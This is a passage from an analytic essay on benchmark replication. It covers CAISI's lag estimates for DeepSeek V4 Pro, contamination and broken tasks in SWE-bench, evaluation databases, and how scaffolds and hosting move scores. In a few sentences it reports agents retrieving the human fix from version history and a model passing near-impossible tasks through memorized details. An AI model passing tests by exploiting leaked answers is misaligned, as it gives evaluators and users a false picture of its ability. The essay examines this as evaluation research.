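To get from nine percentages to a number of months, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the model succeeds with probability

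pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This equation is simpler than the one Ho and colleagues fitted, because it has no parameter for how sharply success rises with ability, but it works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of success are 10^(199/400), or 3.1, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

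It is less clear that DeepSeek picked its benchmarks to flatter the model. Its report has scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro leads on 8 and Opus on 13, though 8 of Opus's leads are less than 2 points. DeepSeek evidently didn't remove the tests on which it lost. It also wrote in the introduction that V4 Pro's reasoning trails the best models by roughly 3 to 6 months, so DeepSeek didn't claim the 2-month figure, which CAISI inferred from the scores.

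Less deliberate selection could produce the same effect. Developers mostly report well-known public benchmarks and use them to guide their work, so models may do better on them than on unfamiliar tests of the same skills. Ho and colleagues found that the advantage on reported benchmarks averaged only two or three months. V4 Pro's advantage is about six months on CAISI's reading, or two to five months starting from DeepSeek's own estimate. One model could have a six-month advantage without contradicting the smaller average.

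### Objections to CAISI's method and motives

The most detailed criticism of the 8-month figure is from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They argue that CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 explain V4 Pro's low rating. CAISI's weighting supports this argument, because these three benchmarks account for half of the total weight. Each domain gets a fifth of the weight, divided equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks used for V4 Pro, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only one in their domain, so each gets 1/5, and PortBench is one of two in its domain, so it gets 1/10.

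Their actual influence on the ratings is larger still. In CAISI's model, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is about 0.25 when a model succeeds 46% of the time and about 0.04 when it succeeds 96% of the time. The mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, therefore barely affect the ratings. This is mostly appropriate, because a test on which every strong model scores 95% can't distinguish between them. But the estimate in months depends on fewer tests than the table suggests.

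Some of those tests also have problems. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 security challenges, and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest. The 32% score therefore depends partly on the same model that CAISI then fitted to it. Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. This matters less, because it seems to have lowered the US models' scores too. According to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models*, the official scores are about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, both around 6 points above CAISI's.

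Brand and Lambert's broader complaint is that CAISI gives every model the same simple scaffold, although developers train their models to work in particular products. They cite Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, as a sign that such setups understate what models can do. Bun has moved from one programming language to another in a change of about a million lines, which is the kind of task PortBench tests but much larger. Brand and Lambert disagree, however, about how far open models are behind closed ones. Brand thinks the two are close in real performance, and Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

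CAISI's next evaluation of this kind used a different suite, so it is only a partial check on whether the lag depends on ARC-AGI-2. It covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The suite did not include ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning. CAISI had also added ExploitBench, in which models try to write working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of about six months. The two evaluations covered different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ARC-AGI-2, but a lag of at least half a year doesn't seem to depend on that test.

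The GLM-5.2 report shows the same pattern of accurate scores and a doubtful general claim. CAISI reproduced the developer's results on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. For its mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Z.ai had also claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%, a difference of about three standard errors. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May.

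CAISI's scores also vary somewhat between reports. Its July 8 report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. About two weeks later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24%.

CAISI also has an interest in the answer. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates." According to the same release, DeepSeek trailed most in software and cybersecurity. V4 Pro later lagged on two of CAISI's own tests in those domains, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. A commitment made before testing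 V4 Pro doesn't remove this foreknowledge. But CAISI also published results that don't suit the Secretary's message, including V4 Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 in mathematics and its lower cost than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

Estimates from outside government are a little lower or about the same. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

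That comparison supports CAISI's suggestion that public tests overstate the ability of open models, and it comes from outside the US government. However, testers who want to protect private tasks often run open models through third-party hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Some of the "private" tests may also favor closed models, because OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems and the ARC tests have passed through commercial services. Finally, the method measures only a relative advantage. If US and Chinese developers all gained equally from familiarity with public benchmarks, the lag would be the same on both kinds of test, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the gain.

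### How a replication reproduces contamination

Familiarity with a test affects the developer's score and the outsider's score in the same way, and so cancels out of the gap between them. Suppose a model can solve a share q of a benchmark's tasks by its own skill, and remembers the solutions to a share c of the rest. Its score is

q + c(1 − q)

With q = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the score is 80%. The developer and an honest outsider would both get this result, and their scores would match for any value of c. But 80% overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar tasks by 20 points.

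NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score on the larger population of similar questions. A replication checks only benchmark accuracy. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark that models have memorized. The scores are real and reproducible, but the conclusion that the models can code is false.

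SWE-bench Verified turned out to have this problem. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI gave two reasons, one of which was faulty tests. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

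The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 rounds to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization adds to a score, but it found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that was needed to pass the tests.

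OpenAI's audit also allows a rough check on later scores. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. CAISI uses a 489-task version, for which the limit would be about 85.5% even if all 11 missing tasks were faulty. CAISI measured Claude Mythos Preview at 89.6%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the model must have passed some tests that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A very capable model might guess what such tests require from the conventions of the surrounding code. Memorization is an obvious alternative explanation, and CAISI's independent measurement does not rule it out.

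Answers can also leak during the test, which CAISI distinguishes from contamination of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents could find the real fix in the project's version history. On the security benchmark Cybench, CAISI found that it had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file. An outsider who reuses the same test environment also repeats such leaks.

This makes Epoch AI's failure to replicate GPT-5.1's score less important. Even if Epoch AI had kept improving its scaffold until its score matched OpenAI's, it would have confirmed a number that OpenAI no longer thought meaningful.

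### The replacement for SWE-bench Verified

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a substitute. It had found some contamination there, but less often, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) dates to July 8.

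This time the reason was broken tasks, not contamination. The best score on the public set of 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

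Some broken tasks can raise scores because their tests are so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The published score could therefore overstate or understate skill, and an exact rerun would reproduce it either way. Not all developers have stopped using the benchmark, which still appeared in Anthropic's September card.

Other coding benchmarks are taking over, and their scores raise the same uncertainty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's September report, gives the company's new small model a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. The previous version of the small model scored 54.4%. Its GPQA Diamond score rose by only one point between versions, but it was already near 90% and had little room to grow. The jump on DeepSWE might reflect much better programming ability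 or training aimed at that sort of task. A replication by Epoch AI or CAISI could confirm the 74.2%, but telling these explanations apart would require new problems.

Held-out tests such as PortBench give models new problems, but nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench's tasks are fair, whether its hidden test cases have faults like those in SWE-bench, or whether its token limit cut some models off. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench. NIST suggests that evaluators who can't publish a whole test should release a representative sample of tasks with the models' transcripts, or at least report their settings and how they checked for cheating. Such a sample would let DeepSeek see whether V4 Pro scored 44% because it ports software badly or because it ran out of tokens.

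## The view that most published scores cannot be checked

The two previous views rest on matched pairs, eight for Epoch AI and 194 for Donahue, but developers and outside testers have published tens of thousands of scores. The EvalEval Coalition is a research group hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. In *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, its members argue that outsiders can check very few of the remaining scores, because only one party has reported them or the settings are missing.

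The coalition's figures describe public databases well. They are weaker evidence about what developers disclose, because a setting can appear in a system card but not in a database.

### How the coalition gathers results

The coalition runs two projects. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for test results. Evaluation Cards is a website that flags problems with the results in that database.

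*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each test run gets one record, covering who ran the test, the model tested, the settings and the scores. Contributors can also attach the model's answer to each question. Conversion programs read the logs of three common harnesses (HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness), and other programs copy scores from leaderboards. Few fields are compulsory, so that contributors can include older, poorly documented results. A blank field can therefore mean that the tester never published the setting, or that whoever copied the score left it out.

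By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results. Some 71% came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, presented the second project in June. It covered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The software first breaks each record into single scores. It then matches names, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as one model, and adds a description of the benchmark where one exists. Finally it checks four things:

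- whether the record includes the settings someone would need to rerun the test
- how fully the benchmark itself is documented
- who reported the score
- whether different reports of the same score disagree

For most tests, the June version checked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, it also checked for the harness, the plan (the steps the software takes the agent through) and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required setting. Every agentic entry lacked both the plan and the limits.

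### What "one party" means

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. That party is usually an outsider rather than the model's developer. On the project's site in November, 92% of scores came from independent testers and 8% from developers.

The share of developer-reported scores that also have an independent score is a more useful figure. In June, 180 pairs had both. If developers supplied about 8% of the results in June too, roughly 4,000 pairs had a developer's score, and fewer than 5% of those also had an independent one. This estimate is crude, but it supports the coalition's view better than the 98.2% figure does.

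Even so, 5% is probably too low, because the database is missing many replications. Reuel and colleagues cite FrontierMath as a benchmark on which only OpenAI had reported a score for GPT-5. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself, but neither Epoch AI nor CAISI is among the 27 organizations that Batzner and colleagues list as sources. The database therefore lacked much of the evidence for the first two views.

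Faulty name matching probably also makes single-party reporting look more common than it is. Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the software had correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors are independent, the software gets all three right about two-thirds of the time (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774 = 0.66). When it treats one benchmark as two, a score that two parties reported looks like two scores with one report each. When it merges two benchmarks into one, it creates false disagreements.

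### Why the disagreement rate is either 7% or 52%

Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates of disagreement. Among model-benchmark pairs reported by several parties, 7.2% had a gap above the project's threshold. Among groups of scores from more than one organization for the same model, benchmark and metric, the rate was 51.9% (94 of 181).

The 7.2% is a share of about 900 pairs (1.8% of 49,865), so about 65 pairs disagreed. Each of the 181 groups belongs to a single pair, so the groups cover at most 181 pairs, and roughly 700 or more pairs have no metric on which the software could compare two organizations. All of these effectively count as agreeing in the 7.2% figure.

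The MMLU-Pro results suggest how this happens. At least two organizations had reported MMLU-Pro results for 166 models, nearly as many as the 181 groups in the whole collection. But the software files HELM's MMLU-Pro scores under the metric "COT correct" (for chain of thought) and keeps them separate from scores labeled "accuracy." It can therefore fail to compare two organizations' scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

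At least 65 of the 181 comparable pairs disagreed, or 36%. The 51.9% figure is higher because it counts metrics, and some pairs disagree on more than one. I would put the true rate among comparable pairs above a third, but they cover a small set of models and benchmarks that was not chosen at random.

Neither rate measures how often outsiders contradict developers, because some of the disagreements are between two outsiders. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two may have tested different models. The flags also don't record which score is higher, so they can't show whether developers tend to report higher scores than outsiders do.

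### A flat threshold of 5%

The software flags a group when the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0% to 100%. It applies the same threshold to every benchmark, regardless of how much chance affects the score.

Vals AI's error margins for GPT-5 are 0.34 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.76 on GPQA, 2.07 on SWE-bench and 5.15 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These look like standard errors for a single run. When two testers each run a benchmark once, the gap between their scores has about the same standard error as one score, as the statistics for GPQA Diamond showed. Two honest testers with identical settings would then differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0, less than 2% of the time on SWE-bench, and practically never on MMLU-Pro.

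The threshold also misses real differences on large benchmarks. A 3-point gap on MMLU-Pro would be almost nine standard errors, but the software would not flag it.

The number of reports matters too, because the software compares the highest and lowest scores. If the scores differ only by chance, the expected spread among eight reports is about 2.5 times the spread between two. The software is therefore most likely to flag the most widely tested models.

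It is hard to say how many of the 94 disagreements are noise. A better rule would compare each gap with its standard error, but Every Eval Ever often lacks the data needed to do this. Averaged across its 31 source formats, only 30% of records give the sample size behind the uncertainty.

### GPT-5 on MATH-500

Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The scores ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. The gap of 14.2 points, or 71 problems, is more than eight standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

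One possible reason is that "GPT-5" can refer to several things. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. One tester may have used the fast model, or told the reasoning model to think only briefly. Alternatively, the lower score may be for the full MATH benchmark, from which MATH-500 is drawn, and the name matching may have treated the two as one benchmark.

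The records don't show whether most published scores can be checked, since 202 of GPT-5's 213 results lacked a temperature or an output limit. Knowing either setting would help only a little. Readers most need to know which model the tester ran and how long it could reason, and the June version didn't check for reasoning effort.

The example also doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated. LLM Stats mostly collects developers' own figures, and if the 84.7% came from OpenAI, then OpenAI's score was the lower of the two.

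Visitors to the site could easily miss the discrepancy. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, the default view shows the median of all the reported results, and readers have to switch to the researcher view to see each source's score.

### Missing from the database or from the system card?

The EvalEval Coalition's stated principle in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* is to treat every absent field as "a claim not made." This is too strong for data copied from elsewhere, because the developer may have published the setting and the program that copied the score may have omitted it.

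Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a useful test. The project's site now looks for eight kinds of setting, and the card gives at least five of them for some benchmarks:

| Setting | What the card gives |
|---|---|
| Reasoning budget | Maximum effort on most tests; medium for the headline FrontierCode score |
| Output length | One million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam; 500 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0 |
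| Harness | A stripped-down mode of Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Test set | All 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0; 166 of the 200 in ProgramBench |
| Attempts | 15 per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

A program that copied only the headline scores would miss all of this. The 500-action cap is the kind of limit that was missing from every agentic entry in June. A detail's absence from the database is therefore poor evidence that the card omits it. One card from one developer can't show how common such disclosure is, and an exact rerun would also require details such as the version of Claude Code.

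OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 support the same point. The index AI Stats lists the FrontierMath score with a note that the model could reason at length and use Python, and had one attempt. These settings were public, but they would not have satisfied the June check, which required a temperature and an output limit.

Some of the most striking figures, such as rates of exactly 100%, probably reflect how the data was collected more than what testers chose to hide. Inspect's log format includes "plan" and "limits", and the Inspect converter copies them. The converter for the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard copies only the accuracy, the standard error and the names of the agent and model. Its records would therefore lack a plan and limits even if the testers had published both.

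I discount the comparison between developers and outsiders for a similar reason. On the 180 pairs with both kinds of score, Reuel and colleagues found that developers' entries had none of the basic settings, while independent entries had 16.6% of them on average, and concluded that the gap is worse in developers' own reporting. But many developer-reported scores probably came through LLM Stats, and the converter for that site keeps the score, a link to its source and details such as price. Independent testers are more likely to have supplied harness logs, which record settings automatically.

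Benchmark documentation has the same problem. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected information, or 3 of 28 fields, mainly because the automated tool that the project relies on had so far described only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among GPT-5's benchmarks, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete.

Some accounts of Every Eval Ever blame developers more directly. Just 2% of all its records name the platform that served the model, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports this as how often model providers identified the platform. Most of the records were copied from research papers, so the figure can't show what model providers disclosed.

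### What missing settings prevent

Missing settings make exact reruns harder, but outsiders can often replicate a score without them. Epoch AI matched eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores using its own prompts. For a test like this, an outsider needs the questions and access to the model, and can choose everything else. The 96.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that 96.5% of scores can't be checked.

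Settings become important when a replication fails, as Epoch AI's did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Missing settings matter most on agentic and coding tests, where developers and outsiders disagree most often and have the most choices to make. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were also most often the only source for agentic results, having alone reported 15.1% of them, compared with 12.5% of results on general benchmarks and 0.8% of safety results.

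Batzner and colleagues showed that better records make it possible to explain why scores differ. They reran three older models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, which publishes the model's answer to every question, and compared the scores question by question. Most scores matched, and the researchers could trace the causes of several differences, which a comparison of overall scores would have revealed but not explained. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia model were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but nonzero score. On another test, the two runs had used different examples because the order of the data had changed.

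Cost is a fairly small obstacle for simple tests. IBM Research estimates that rerunning everything in the database would cost up to $370,000, or about $1.60 per result. But the estimate excludes agentic tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, which make up most of what a current system card reports.

### Changes since June

By November 11 the collection had grown from 50,461 to 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the site's front page, reported that 78% of them were missing a setting, down from 96.5%. Output length (77%) and decoding settings such as temperature (76%) were missing most often.

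This fall isn't good evidence that reporting improved, because the coalition changed the test. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists the eight kinds of setting that the site now checks, up from two. However, any one of several fields can now satisfy each check. For example, a limit on the number of messages counts as disclosing the output length. If a record doesn't indicate whether the test was agentic, the software skips the checks that apply only to agents. A very sparse record can therefore face fewer checks than a detailed one.

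The EvalEval Coalition's guide for policymakers still uses the older figure, putting the share of scores with a complete setup at about 3%. That fits the June method, while the front page implies 22%. The guide also argues that regulators can't rely on a score that nobody can reproduce. This is reasonable, but a regulator who took the 3% literally would underestimate how many scores outsiders can test.

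The front page also gives new disagreement rates. When one organization tested the same model under different settings, its scores differed by more than 5% in 475 of 2,761 groups, or 17%. Different organizations disagreed 21% of the time. The page doesn't give the count behind the 21%, so I wouldn't read it as a fall from 51.9%. If the two November rates are roughly comparable, scores from different organizations disagree only slightly more often than scores from one organization using different settings.

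### Forty reports on open-weight models

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, November 2026) avoids the copying problem by reviewing developers' own documents, a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Only 8 reports included any third-party evaluation. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, and in 8 they had rerun the rivals under a single setup.

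The bar for a third-party evaluation was low. The report on Mistral 7B passed because it mentions an independent human evaluation. But the sample runs from 2020 to 2026 and includes small research models, so it isn't a sample of frontier system cards. Two AI models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the supporting quotations were real, but no person had checked the coding. The two coders agreed fairly well on the items about evaluation.

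The 8 out of 40 figure also covers only what developers included at release. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model later, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the report for such a model has no outside evaluation, readers have to wait for one, and many of the less popular models may never get one.

The copied scores are more worrying for anyone who counts agreements between reports. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, for instance, matched a score from a table that Moonshot published about its own model. If a developer copies a rival's score and a database records the copy as a second report, the two will match exactly, even though only one party ran the test.

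## Whether the test setup explains the gaps

When an outsider gets a lower score than the developer, the developer may have overstated the result, or the outsider's setup may have limited the model's performance. gu-log and CAISI both attribute low independent scores on SWE-bench Verified to the setup, but Donahue's average gap of 5 points fits either explanation.

Testers have changed a single model's score by 10 to 40 points by changing only the test setup, which is more than most of the gaps between published and independent scores. In the most closely investigated cases, a better setup closed nearly the whole gap. Setup is therefore a more likely explanation than inflated scores for a typical gap on a coding test, although this doesn't rule out that some developers inflate their scores.

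### Scaffolds

On agentic tests, the scaffold usually affects scores more than any other part of the setup. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The 15-point change is about as large as the gap between Moonshot's published score for Kimi K2 Thinking (71.3%) and CAISI's (56.2%), so a difference in scaffolds could explain that gap without any exaggeration by Moonshot.

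The choice of scaffold can make a developer seem to have overstated or understated its score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with the standard scaffold of the SEAL leaderboard and 55.4% with Claude Code. Anthropic's published score was 52.0%. An outsider would therefore conclude that Anthropic's figure was about 6 points too high if they used the first scaffold, or about 3 points too low if they used the second. The same paper cites swings of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

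Scaffolds seem to matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that difference may come from the models rather than the scaffold.

A recent experiment seems at first to show that scaffolds barely matter. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained just 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But single pass-or-fail results are very noisy, so a small share of their variance can still mean a noticeable difference in average scores. If the overall success rate is p and the scaffold explains a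 share s of the variance, the standard deviation of the average scores across scaffolds is

√(s × p(1 − p))

With s = 0.003 and p = 0.5, this is 2.7 points, so the best and worst of three scaffolds would be about 6 points apart. By the same formula, the best and worst models would be nearly 20 points apart, about three times as much. The 6-point difference between scaffolds is still larger than the average gap Donahue found.

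The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. If a tester set a tight token limit, the two scaffolds could easily produce different scores.

Similar total scores can also hide large differences on individual tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without making it better or worse overall. The paper estimates an 84% probability that these task-by-task differences are larger between scaffolds than between models.

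### Hosting companies and programming interfaces

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and outsiders often rent access from a hosting company instead of running the model themselves. To measure how much the host matters, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different companies and kept everything else the same. GLM-4.6's scores varied the most. It scored around 80% through the best hosts and below 40% through the worst, according to the description of Epoch AI's chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Published and independent scores on this benchmark usually agree to within a point or two.

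Epoch AI traced the low scores to ordinary faults. Some hosts rejected requests after receiving too many. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or cut the model off at a lower token limit than they advertised. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's Bedrock service through the reseller OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b was lost, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts made more errors with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, which is a problem for testers who want to publish soon after a release.

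The 40-point spread overstates how far off published comparisons could be. Epoch AI wanted to measure the hosts' reliability, so it marked an answer wrong if the request still failed after three retries. It almost always resolves such errors before publishing scores on its benchmarking site.

Testers can find these faults by checking their scores against published ones, but this makes a match somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if every tester had fixed the setup in advance. Epoch AI says that testers often have to experiment with hosts until they can replicate a known score, and CAISI used DeepSeek's GPQA score to check its own setup. A tester will look for a fault if its score is 8 points too low, but will probably stop looking once the score matches. If a developer had inflated its score by a few points, this troubleshooting could hide part of the inflation, although it could hardly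 produce a match with a score that the model cannot reach.

Scores can also depend on the programming interface, the format in which the tester's software exchanges messages with the model. Chat Completions is convenient for testing many models because nearly every host supports it. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 points higher through MiniMax's own interface than through Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test in which the agent deals with a simulated user. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. Both companies have a reason to promote their own interfaces, but work on gpt-oss, described below, shows that a poorly matched format can seriously hurt performance.

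### Machine resources

An agent that writes and runs software also needs memory, processing power and time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had stopped any task that exceeded these amounts even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

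Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, and the model's score rose by 6 points. Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score didn't change significantly, because most of the runs that no longer hit these errors still failed. Beyond that level, errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points but the score rose by almost 4 points, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory.

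One task asks the AI model to fit a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works when memory is plentiful, but under a strict memory limit the installation runs out of memory before the AI model has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way. Generous and strict setups therefore test somewhat different skills, and neither is obviously the correct version of the benchmark.

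Resources mattered less on SWE-bench, where the score on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads smaller than 3 points on agentic tests unless the setups match.

Time limits add to the effect. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran models on Terminal-Bench 2 with the benchmark's memory and time limits and again without either. The authors work at Amazon, which built its own scaffold for the study. Across the 12 Claude, Gemini and GPT models that it ran both ways, removing the limits added an average of 5.8 points, but the gain varied a lot:

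| Model | With limits (%) | Without limits (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | +9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | +0.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.2 by more than 9 points with limits but by 1.4 points without them, which is well within the margin of error.

### Prompts and temperature

Prompts and temperature now make little difference on simple tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Chance could produce that range on a test of 198 questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. This helps explain why published GPQA scores replicate well even though common testing tools use different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

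Older models' scores were more sensitive to the test setup. In 2023, two testing programs gave LLaMA-65B scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU because they used different prompts and extracted the answers differently. An effect of that size could easily account for the 10-point GPQA gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, although nobody has shown that it does.

### Epoch AI's overhaul of SWE-bench Verified

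An independent score can be too low, though people often treat it as the true one and doubt the developer's. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI released an overhauled setup for SWE-bench Verified, version 2.0.0, and reran its key models. The same models scored higher, so the earlier scores had understated what they could do.

Epoch AI's change log doesn't list the scores before and after the change, so it isn't clear how many points models lost because of the old setup. The default chart on the site now leaves out results from before version 2.0.0.

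The new setup gives the model a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. It allows 2 million tokens of new text per task and 20 million of repeated text, limits that models rarely reach unless they get stuck in a loop. It also blocks internet access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix. A day after the overhaul, Epoch AI added two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as alternative scaffolds.

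Even after the overhaul, GPT-5.1 scored 68% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%, according to gu-log, both below OpenAI's figures. Gupta and colleagues, who had adapted their scaffold to GPT models, later ran GPT-5.2 on the full benchmark five times and got 79.3%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. That is close to the 80.0% OpenAI had reported, and about 5 points above the other independent tester's score for the same model. On this evidence, 74% probably understated what GPT-5.2 could do on the benchmark.

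### The 15.6-point gap for GPT-4o

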